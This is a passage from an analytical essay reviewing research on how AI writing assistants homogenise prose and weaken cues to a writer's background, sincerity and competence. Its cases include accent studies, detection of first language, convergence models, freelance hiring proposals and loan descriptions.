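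Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to separate these two explanations in the best-known experiment on accent, reported in *Why Don't We Believe Non-Native Speakers?* (2010). They had listeners rate the truth of trivia statements, and told them that the speakers were only reciting what someone else had written. Listeners still gave lower ratings to statements in a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation, which resembles Oppenheimer's, is that accented speech takes more effort to understand and listeners mistake the effort for doubt. When they explained this to a second group, the listeners corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones. The finding is not secure, since Souza and Markman found no effect of accent in similar experiments in 2013.

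If difficulty lowers credibility, unfamiliar grammar should make writing less credible too. A writer who seems incompetent may then also seem less honest. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) combined studies of the behaviour that people associate with lying and found a strong correlation, 0.59, between seeming incompetent and seeming deceptive. The data concern behaviour in general, not second-language prose, but people may well link the two qualities when they judge writing too.

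### Can readers still tell a writer's first language?

Han could ask an assistant to add her missing articles. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) measured how far such help hides a writer's native language. They trained two language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, to sort research abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested the models on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

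| Years of publication | Accuracy of Qwen3 | Accuracy of Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

Only the first fall is statistically significant. It coincides with the arrival of good machine translation around 2016, several years before ChatGPT. The averages also combine very different results for different languages. Qwen3's F1 score for Japanese writers fell from 0.76 to 0.46 over the whole period, while its score for Chinese writers hardly changed. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) British writers also became harder to identify, and the models mostly mistook them for Americans.

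Utami and Sasano then had three AI models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. Average F1 scores dropped by 0.15 to 0.35, more than they had fallen over the whole period without rewriting. For abstracts published up to 2015, rewriting by GPT-4o cut Qwen3's score from 0.73 to 0.46. Utami and Sasano treat these drops as an upper limit, since real authors don't run every abstract through an assistant.

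The study has only 50 abstracts for each language and period, some of them duplicates, and it infers native language from authors' names and the countries where they work. It also measures what a trained classifier can find, which may be much more than a reader notices. Without that training, Qwen3 was right about only 38% of the oldest abstracts and 15% of the newest. A reader who wants to know where the authors come from can usually look at their names, as Utami and Sasano did. Rewriting removes a source of difficulty and a reminder of the writer's background, but a prejudiced reader may find other clues to that background.

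### Whether losing the cues is a gain

Even so, there is a good case that readers and writers are better off without the old cues. Readers could barely tell lies from truths, so they lose little by giving up the cues they used to judge sincerity. Their judgements of intelligence depended partly on fonts. Polished English takes less effort for people who grew up with it, regardless of how much they know about cardiology. Han may spend an evening on a letter that Whitlock could write in ten minutes. An assistant saves her the evening, and it may push the man towards the better evidence Goldman describes, such as her credentials and whether she has anything to sell.

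Ramsoomair thinks that AI assistance makes matters worse for marginalised speakers. She draws on José Medina's idea of "epistemic friction", the productive tension between people who see things differently. She argues that language models favour dominant ways of speaking, and that by smoothing over differences they remove occasions for a reader to notice that his own outlook is incomplete. Her argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and much of it concerns the content of what models write. But it identifies a cost that the case for assistance leaves out, which is that if Han gets a fair hearing only by sounding like Whitlock, the man has learned nothing about how to read her own prose.

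A cue can be biased between groups and still be informative within each one. In a hypothetical sample of 100 native speakers and 100 second-language writers, each group includes 30 experts. Among native speakers, 90% of experts and 40% of others write polished letters. Among second-language writers, the figures are 40% and 10%.

| Writers | Experts among polished letters | Experts among unpolished letters |
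|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Second-language writers | 12 of 19 (63%) | 18 of 81 (22%) |
| Everyone | 39 of 74 (53%) | 21 of 126 (17%) |

A reader who ignores writers' language background will use the bottom row. On average, this reader will judge a native speaker 36.5% likely to be an expert and a second-language writer 23.5% likely, although the true figure for both is 30%. Polish is still good evidence of expertise in both groups, and it is stronger evidence among second-language writers because so few of the non-experts write polished prose.

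If everyone has an assistant that polishes every letter, the reader gives every writer a 30% chance of being an expert, and the bias between the groups disappears. His estimate rises from 17% for the 18 second-language experts whose letters were unpolished and falls from 53% for the 12 who had learned to write polished English. A reader who kept the cue and used the row for the writer's own group could have treated the groups equally on average and still distinguished some experts from non-experts.

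That reader needs to know each writer's background and what polish means within it. Bond and DePaulo's results suggest that some knowledge of what is normal for a person helps a little. In experiments that tested this, judges who had already seen or heard the sender were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. The man has one letter from Han and does not know how cardiologists in Seoul write English. He is likely to use the bottom row, and if he tries to correct for her background, he may apply the prejudice that Miranda Fricker describes.

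## Why assistants write alike and how far human writing has converged

The examples so far depend on the assumption that an assistant would give Whitlock, Dunne and Han much the same prose. The way companies train assistants makes this likely, and most experiments on rewriting support it. It is less clear whether people's published writing has become more alike since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

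### Where the shared style comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues argue in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) that this training favours the most common phrasings. Suppose that 40% of people who answer a stranger's letter begin by thanking the writer, and the rest begin in hundreds of different ways. A program that always chose the likeliest opening would begin every reply with thanks. But prediction alone need not reduce variety, since a program that chose each opening as often as people do would be as varied as they are. Variety falls when the program favours the likelier choices, and later training can push it further that way.

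In that later training, developers show the model examples of good answers. They then usually have raters compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. This can turn a slight preference among a limited group of raters into a near-universal habit. If raters prefer a courteous opening to a blunt one six times in ten, the model may open courteously almost every time, because raters choose that opening more often.

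Models from different developers do not all have the same writing habits. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two models through their later training. Each model developed its own conventions while learning from examples, and preference training then strengthened some of them and weakened others.

This matters mainly because so many people share the same few assistants. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of language models at over a billion. Most of them use one of a handful of products. If Whitlock and Dunne both paste their drafts into ChatGPT, the same learned habits affect both letters.

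### Do different assistants write alike?

If Whitlock used ChatGPT and Dunne used Claude, their letters might differ more. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI legal judgements, gives reasons to expect the letters to be similar even then: the models have similar designs, are trained on the same prediction task and go through overlapping kinds of later training.

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In another test, answers to paraphrased versions of a question were almost as similar as repeated answers to the original.

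*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer ideas such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In a set of the original answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

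Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs still passed the original convergence threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but we can't tell how much of it is specific to AI without human answers for comparison. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tasks and found the models' answers much more alike.

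A river is a choice of content, however, and two writers can compare time to a river in very different prose. Qiu and colleagues separated content from style by comparing 18 models on 25 measures, using 279 open-ended questions and at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure they calculated

*N* = (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>between</sub>) / (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>within</sub>),

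where *D*<sub>between</sub> is the average distance between different models' answers to a question, *D*<sub>within</sub> is the distance between one model's own answers to it, and *D*<sub>random</sub> is the distance between answers picked at random across all models and questions. *N* is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers do.

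| What the measure compares | *N* |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.91 |
| Mix of emotional words | 0.80 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.72 |
| Mix of grammatical words such as "the" and "of" | 0.70 |
| Length of answer | 0.43 |
| Exact wording | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Way of opening | 0.12 |
| Way of closing | 0.10 |

The models' answers were similar in content and broadly similar in grammar, but each model had its own wording and its own way of beginning and ending. On most of the measures that changed between 2024 and 2026, each new model's answers became more alike, while the differences between models grew. Most of the 18 models were smaller open ones, so the figures may differ for the assistants that most people use.

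A mixture of assistants would therefore keep some variety in the newsletter's letters. The man could use that variety to identify which product a writer used, but not to judge the writer's competence unless experts and non-experts choose different products. The similarity in content could mislead him more. By Goldman's test, agreement between two correspondents may add little evidence even if they used different assistants, because similar training could have produced both answers.

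### What rewriting does to a writer's style

These comparisons leave out the writer's own draft. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite 300 personal stories under three different instructions. The stories included Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories.

When he asked them to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three shifted each of his 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Words became 8.5% longer and commas 67% more frequent, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also used fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns like "realization". In one story, a young person who was "absolutely broken" after a break-up wrote "I'm", and the rewrite changed it to "I am".

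Writing converges when the variation between writers falls. If an assistant lengthened every writer's average word by half a letter, their writing would not converge, because they would differ just as much as before. Van Nuenen tested for convergence separately on 58 measures. Claude reduced the variation on 78% of them, Gemini on 74% and GPT-5.4 on 60%. Claude's median reduction was 26%, but when van Nuenen combined the measures, the average distance of Claude's rewrites from the centre of the group fell by only 9%.

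He also tried to match each rewrite to its source by finding the original with the most similar style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by guessing. So how much of the original style survives depends a good deal on the assistant, even though all three change style in the same direction.

Asking for a plain rewrite, with no mention of improvement, made almost no difference. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by about a third. This mostly stopped the loss of contractions but did little to preserve first-person pronouns or the original mix of grammatical words. If Dunne told the assistant to keep his voice, it might correct his "dont" to "don't" but still remove some of his "I"s.

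Sourati and colleagues ran a similar test with the older models GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. They took 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all written before ChatGPT, and had the models rewrite them. For each text they calculated a complexity score from five measures, including the proportion of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They report that rewriting cut the variance of these scores by a statistically significant 21–50%.

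Of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source in their main table, ten show a significant fall in variance, of about 18% or more. Another shows a fall that could be due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, but this change is not significant either. Rewriting usually makes texts more alike, but not always. The age of the models would be a serious weakness if this were the only such test, but van Nuenen's 2026 results agree.

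### What the rewritten text still reveals

Sourati and colleagues looked more directly at how much readers can still learn about a writer, which a fall in variance does not show. They used texts whose authors' characteristics they already knew: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 students' essays, Facebook posts by 2,691 people and 711 responses to news articles. They trained classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into groups, to predict these characteristics from the original texts, and then applied the same classifiers to rewritten versions. The table gives average F1 scores.

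| What the classifier predicts | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |

By their count, the classifiers' scores fell by about 6 points on average, though every score stayed above chance. Before the rewriting, the classifiers had been only 11 to 20 points better than guessing. Rewriting removed between a third and a half of that advantage for most characteristics, and about 85% of it for age.

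The classifiers had been trained on unassisted prose and were not retrained, so they were like a reader who has never heard of AI assistants. A reader who learns what these characteristics look like in assisted text may recover some of the lost accuracy. Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to label writers as older, male and Democratic, with stronger moral concerns and less empathy. The effect was largest for party, with many Republicans' speeches misclassified as Democrats'.

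Sourati and colleagues checked which known links between people's characteristics and the words they use remained in the rewritten essays. In the original essays, more neurotic students used more negative emotional words, and the correlation was similar after rewriting (0.190 before and 0.199 after). Women's tendency to use more of these words than men shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. The link between long words and openness to experience also lost significance.

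Sourati and colleagues describe these changes as selective erosion, but some are tiny. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for instance, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

These characteristics do not include competence or sincerity. The study shows that rewriting weakens many of the links between people and their prose, so links with expertise probably weaken too, but it gives no likelihood ratio for expertise. A reader judging medical advice may be better off without cues to the writer's gender or political party.

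The pull towards particular groups may also be cultural. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, which found that AI suggestions move writing towards Western styles and reduce cultural nuance. Ramsoomair has a similar worry about dominant ways of speaking. If the finding holds for letters, Han's writing has to change more than Whitlock's to reach the same style.

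### Changes of meaning

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves meaning while making style more uniform. In their data, 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of texts by eye and rated nearly all the pairs very similar in meaning.

Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and asked three AI assistants to revise the same first drafts using the same comments. The assistants made larger changes than the students had, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes had gone in many different directions. This was true even when the assistants were told to correct only the grammar.

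One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which removed the student's hedge and added some optimism about the technology. A high similarity score would not rule out such a change, because a sentence can keep its topic and nearly all its words while its conclusion changes. But Abdulhai and colleagues also rely on embeddings for much of their case, and Qiu and colleagues found that embeddings partly reflect grammar, so some apparent changes in meaning may be changes in style.

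A second experiment asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone and 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they wished. Those who had the assistant write much of their text produced neutral essays at a 69% higher rate than those who wrote alone. But they had chosen to rely heavily on the assistant, and people with no strong view about money may be more inclined to do that. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the unassisted ones. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as those who wrote alone.

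An assistant's changes to style are therefore hard to separate from changes to testimony. Dunne's "don't" became "discuss" in the invented example in the first section, and the student's hedge disappeared in a real one. A hedge is both a stylistic cue and part of the claim, so removing "perhaps" makes a writer sound more certain and also makes his claim stronger.

### Putting one's own style back

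In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit an assistant's draft until it sounds like them. The 81 participants worked on tasks for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote alone for some tasks, and for others they supplied the details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and spent at least two minutes editing it.

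Baumler and colleagues compared styles with a program designed to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, not just towards human writing in general. Even so, the edited texts remained closer to AI prose, and typically to other people's edited texts, than to the same person's unassisted writing. They also varied less from person to person than unassisted texts did, but more than the unedited drafts.

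The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written from scratch. They may have been right about the features they cared about, since the program counts many habits that a writer would never notice. The details in the texts were also invented to protect privacy, and someone writing real vows might edit for longer than two minutes. But a writer's feeling that a text sounds like them is evidently a poor guide to how much of their style it retains.

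### A model of repeated use

So far each text has passed through an assistant once. People who use an assistant every day may also begin to write like it without its help. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens to a population of such writers.

The model represents a writer's style as a set of probabilities, one for each of a list of features such as word choices or sentence patterns. In every round, writer *i* sees the assistant's suggestions and moves part of the way towards a target style:

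*p<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α<sub>i</sub>*) *p<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + *α<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *p<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the writer's style in round *t*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the target and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the adaptation rate. In the simplest case everyone has the same target, the assistant's own style. Suppose that Dunne uses a contraction in 80% of the places where one is possible, Whitlock in 20% and the assistant in 10%. With an adaptation rate of 0.1, Dunne moves to 73% after one round and Whitlock to 19%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 54, and each further round reduces the remaining gap by a tenth.

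Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of writers. For two styles *p* and *q*, with *x* halfway between them, it is

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *x*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *x*), where KL(*p* ‖ *x*) = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*x<sub>k</sub>*).

With base-2 logarithms, this is how many bits of information one observed feature gives a reader about which of two equally likely writers produced it. At first, seeing whether a letter has "don't" or "do not" gives 0.28 bits about whether Dunne or Whitlock wrote it. After 37 rounds, it gives less than a thousandth of a bit.

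Diversity falls exponentially in this case. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that it is no greater than *ε* after

*t* ≥ ln(2/*ε*) / *α*<sub>min</sub>

rounds, where *α*<sub>min</sub> is the slowest writer's adaptation rate. With a rate of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, this comes to ln(40)/0.1, or about 37 rounds. The figure is a guarantee that holds for any starting styles, and convergence may be faster. Dunne and Whitlock need only ten rounds. A round is not a fixed length of time, so the result can't be turned into a forecast in months or years.

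Most writers do not want to sound exactly like ChatGPT. A more realistic target mixes the writer's preferred style *r<sub>i</sub>* with the assistant's style *q*:

*a<sub>i</sub>* = (1 − *λ*) *r<sub>i</sub>* + *λq*,

where *λ* is the pressure to conform. The gap between two writers then settles at 1 − *λ* times the gap between their preferred styles. If *λ* is 0.8 and Dunne and Whitlock prefer their original habits, they end up at 24% and 12%, and their difference of 12 points lasts indefinitely.

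Sourati and colleagues expect uniformity to grow as developers train new models on assisted text. In this model, such feedback has a different effect. If the assistant keeps learning from the average of what Dunne and Whitlock write, its own rate of contractions rises to 50% and the two men settle at 56% and 44%. They are still 12 points apart, but around a style nearer their own. (Diversity as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence can still change, because it depends on where the styles lie as well as on the gap.)

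Personalised assistants preserve more of the difference. If a share *ρ* of what each assistant learns comes from its own user and the rest from everyone, the final gap is (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ρλ*) times the original one. For Dunne and Whitlock that means 26 points when *ρ* is two-thirds, and the full 60 when each assistant learns only from its user. In simulations with 100 writers, full personalisation left three times as much diversity as no personalisation (0.171 compared with 0.057). But personalisation would not necessarily help the man with two letters, because a quack may prefer to sound like a cardiologist, and a personalised assistant would move towards that style.

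Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming brings a reward *b*, since standard prose is easy to read and institutions often favour it. It has a cost *c*, because the writer gives up a style he likes. Each writer also places a value *θ* on being different from the others. When *b* is greater than *θ*, a writer who considers only himself chooses

*λ* = (*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*).

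With *b* = 3 and *c* = *θ* = 1, everyone conforms by two-thirds. But when Dunne moves towards the assistant's style, Han's letters stand out less from his, and he has no reason to take her loss into account. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would count her loss and choose *λ* = ½ in this example. Writers would then keep half of their original distinctiveness instead of a third, making diversity 2.25 times as great on the model's squared measure. Han loses even if she refuses to conform, because her loss comes from what the others do.

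If nobody values being different, conformity is simply useful standardisation. The formulas also assume that each writer departs from the norm in a separate direction, and Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate any of the numbers from real writers. The formulas count the value of difference to other writers, so what readers lose when a cue disappears would be an additional loss.

### Has published writing converged?

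The model assumes that people's own habits drift towards the assistant's, and there is some support for this in speech. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yakura and co-authors, who found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in academics' unscripted talk on podcasts after its release.

Sourati and colleagues assembled the largest body of evidence that people's writing is converging. Their paper covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them in three collections tracked over time: 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The collections run from January 2018 to November 2024, except for Patch, which ends in November 2023. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in complexity and used a detector to estimate how many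 were AI-written.

| Collection | Trend in variation before ChatGPT | Change after its release | Did AI use predict later variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Falling | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes, five months ahead |
| Reddit | No clear trend | Began to fall | Yes, up to 20 months ahead |
| Patch | Rising slightly | Dropped at once, then fell slowly | No |

The abstracts were growing more alike well before ChatGPT, so only the faster pace needs a new explanation. At Patch, the later decline was barely significant (p = 0.049). It was also sudden, which is odd because people took up ChatGPT gradually and one would expect its effects to be gradual too. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editors at Patch may have limited the use of AI or evened out its effects.

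The last column reports Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another but don't establish causation. After accounting for 20 months of history in each series, the Reddit test had only 21 degrees of freedom left and the Patch test only 8. The failure to find a link at Patch is therefore weak evidence that there was none, and the Reddit result is less secure than its p-value of 0.002 suggests.

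Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from 2.5 million full papers published between 2015 and 2025. They tested 14,484 common words and found that 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71, including "delve", rose and then fell back. "Underscore" became more common, while "good" and "happen" became less common. Lexical diversity, the variety of words within a paper, showed no significant change of direction in any of five fields.

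Bekkerman and colleagues also measured how much pairs of papers differed in their words and technical terms. Physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. Computer-science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, but this trend slowed slightly after 2021. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of that convergence disappeared when they removed standard phrases about licensing and authors' contributions.

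These results are good evidence against a collapse in the range of scientific topics, but weaker evidence about style. Two papers on different subjects share few words even if their prose is similar, so the distance between them mostly reflects content. Bekkerman and colleagues also call the thousand or so affected words negligible beside the millions of distinct words in their data. But most of those millions must be very rare, and the affected words make up about 7% of the common words they tested.

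Kosch and colleagues looked more closely at style in all 14,262 papers from the main conference on human–computer interaction from 1982 to 2026. A program using only grammatical words such as "of" and "across" could pick the later of two papers, one from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. So the prose had changed, not just the topics. Yet Kosch and colleagues found little sign that papers had become more alike, since sentence lengths varied as much as before and the vocabulary within each paper had become richer.

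The richer vocabulary is weak evidence against convergence. In van Nuenen's experiment, one of the same measures of variety within a text rose by 53% after rewriting, while the texts became more alike. Assistants avoid repeating words, and if they do this for everybody, each paper becomes more varied but the differences between papers can still shrink.

A better test is how often different papers share the same four-word phrases. In the samples that Kosch and colleagues compared, between 0.37% and 0.41% of these phrases appeared in more than one paper over the decade to 2020. The figure rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise started before authors had ChatGPT and ended when they were probably using it most, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it.

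The experiments show a clearer effect than the published record does, as Utami and Sasano also found when they traced authors' native languages. This is partly because an experimenter rewrites every text, while many authors use an assistant for a few paragraphs or not at all, and some edit out what it adds. Scientific papers also had strict conventions long before 2022, so they had less variety to lose. Stories on Reddit have few such conventions, and their variation began to fall only after ChatGPT arrived. A letter like Dunne's is probably closer to those stories than to a conference paper.

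## Competence cues in hiring and lending

To measure what readers lose when writing becomes more alike, researchers need to know both how people wrote and how capable they were. Few collections of letters record both, but online freelance marketplaces come close. On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a small job and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The site records each proposal, how long the freelancer spent on it, and the employer's rating of the finished work.

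### What tailoring was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications for them. The cue they measured is tailoring, or how far a proposal engages with the particular job. A language model gave each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were generic and covered relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear and mostly grammatical English, and a professional tone. The score counts tailoring double:

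*s* = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + generic points).

The score runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

The measure of effort was the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. The same worker's proposals tended to score higher for tailoring when she spent longer on them, so the link doesn't just reflect differences between careful and careless people.

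Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the score and the price each affected an applicant's chance of getting the job. Among applications that employers had probably looked at, scoring one more point raised that chance as much as cutting the price by about $9. A typical difference between proposals (one standard deviation) was a little under three points, which was worth about $26 when the average bid was $149.

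Employers had good reason to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals. Among the workers they hired, those whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This link shrank by about 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort. Tailoring therefore seems to have worked as a costly signal of the kind Spence described, partly by showing which workers had made an effort. Five-star ratings may also reward care as much as skill, so tailoring was not purely a cue to competence.

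By contrast, generic points such as clean English and a professional tone had no detectable value to employers on this site. Dunne's note to the man with the irregular heartbeat was misspelt, but it addressed his own age and kidneys, and these employers paid extra for roughly that kind of specificity.

### After the assistants arrived

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. In the last four months of Galdin and Silbert's data, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT.

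The standard deviation of the tailoring scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, because many workers still sent generic text. But among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, and a higher score no longer predicted a five-star job, although effort still did. This is the failure described earlier, in which a cue keeps varying after it stops tracking the quality people use it to judge.

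Employers noticed, at least in part, and now valued an extra point at about $3 instead of $9. But because the scores were more spread out, they still valued a one-standard-deviation difference at about $15. They may therefore have been paying for a cue that carried little information, though the later estimate used only 1,659 hires and could have missed a weak link.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) followed the same tool through its first five months, using 5.8 million proposals for programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured tailoring on a scale from 0 to 1 by the words a proposal shares with the job post, giving rarer words more weight. One employer wanted a section of a website to scroll sideways and suggested a way to activate it. The tool's proposal restated the request and presented the employer's suggestion as "my solution". It scored 0.54, while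 workers who later got access to the tool had averaged 0.11 before it was introduced.

Using the tool raised a proposal's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and workers who had tailored least before gained most from access to it. Over the same months, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that the employer starts) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Even before the tool, tailoring explained only 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, after allowing for price, reputation and other factors. With about 50 applicants for each job, chance and applicants' other characteristics mattered far more.

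The 52% comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The "before" period began after ChatGPT's release and included the launch of GPT-4, so the true loss since 2022 could be larger. Employers may also have read less carefully because they had more applications to read. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But less careful reading is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Cui and colleagues controlled for the number of applications and found no large increase.

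Workers who didn't use the tool lost out as well. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, but workers must have written others themselves, and employers discounted those too. Employers who had hired on the site shortly before the tool arrived cut the weight they gave tailoring by 51%, while other employers cut it by 29%.

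Employers may have rewarded something other than tailoring. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, her chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, drafts that workers spent longer on had lower tailoring scores, so tailoring is unlikely to explain the advantage. Editing may restore something employers like, or workers may edit more when a job suits them.

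### Who gets the work

None of this shows whether employers now hire worse people. Nobody has a direct measure of these freelancers' ability, so Galdin and Silbert inferred it with a model of the pre-ChatGPT market. In the model, as in Spence's, abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, so they could estimate a worker's ability and her cost of doing the job from her effort and price. The estimated correlation between tailoring scores and ability is 0.55, so the scores account for about 30% of the variation in ability. But the ability estimates are based partly on the effort behind the proposals, so the correlation doesn't show how well the scores would match a separate test of skill.

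The 19% fall in hiring from the ablest fifth, mentioned earlier, comes from their simulation of this market without any proposals. If those workers had been getting 30 of every 100 jobs, they would now get about 24. In the simulation, employers saw only prices and visible facts such as reputation and country, and they hired workers from the least able fifth 14% more often.

Employers in the simulation pick workers less well, partly because the visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. They also give more weight to price, and more able workers tend to charge more because the work costs them more. Wages fall by 5%. Employers hire weaker workers for less and are slightly better off overall, while workers lose about 4% of their gains from the market. The total gain to both sides falls by only 1%, so the simulated change affects who gets the work much more than how much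 the market produces.

These results come from a model, and no one has observed such a shift in hiring. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still valued a one-standard-deviation difference in tailoring more than half as much as they had before. By design, the simulation also leaves out any other changes AI may have caused, such as in how well freelancers code.

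Cui and colleagues found that after the tool's launch, employers filled about the same share of jobs, workers completed about the same share, and neither bids nor wages moved noticeably. Employers gave 22% more weight to reputation when choosing whom to contact, which may have made up for some of the loss. But weaker workers could have filled and completed as many jobs, and Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the workers hired. Workers had also used the tool for only about one proposal in six. These findings make a sudden collapse in hiring unlikely, but don't show whether the most able freelancers lost work.

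Lenders face a similar problem when borrowers explain in their own words why they want a loan. These descriptions give lenders *soft information*, which they can't get from figures like a credit score. According to *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* (2026), AI rewriting makes loans look better but leaves less soft information in the descriptions, because they become more alike. If borrowers used AI, lenders would put money into the wrong loans and their returns would fall by about 15%, though this too is a calculation and not a record of actual losses. Lenders could recover some of the information by allowing for AI use in their decisions.

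The rewriting especially helps borrowers with good credit, who had tended to rely on their credit and write less well. In the model by Cowgill and colleagues, readers can become more accurate when stronger senders gain much more than weaker ones. Lenders do not seem to become more accurate here, presumably because they can already see the credit score. Descriptions are useful to them for what the score leaves out, such as differences between borrowers with the same score.

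### When the cue is polish

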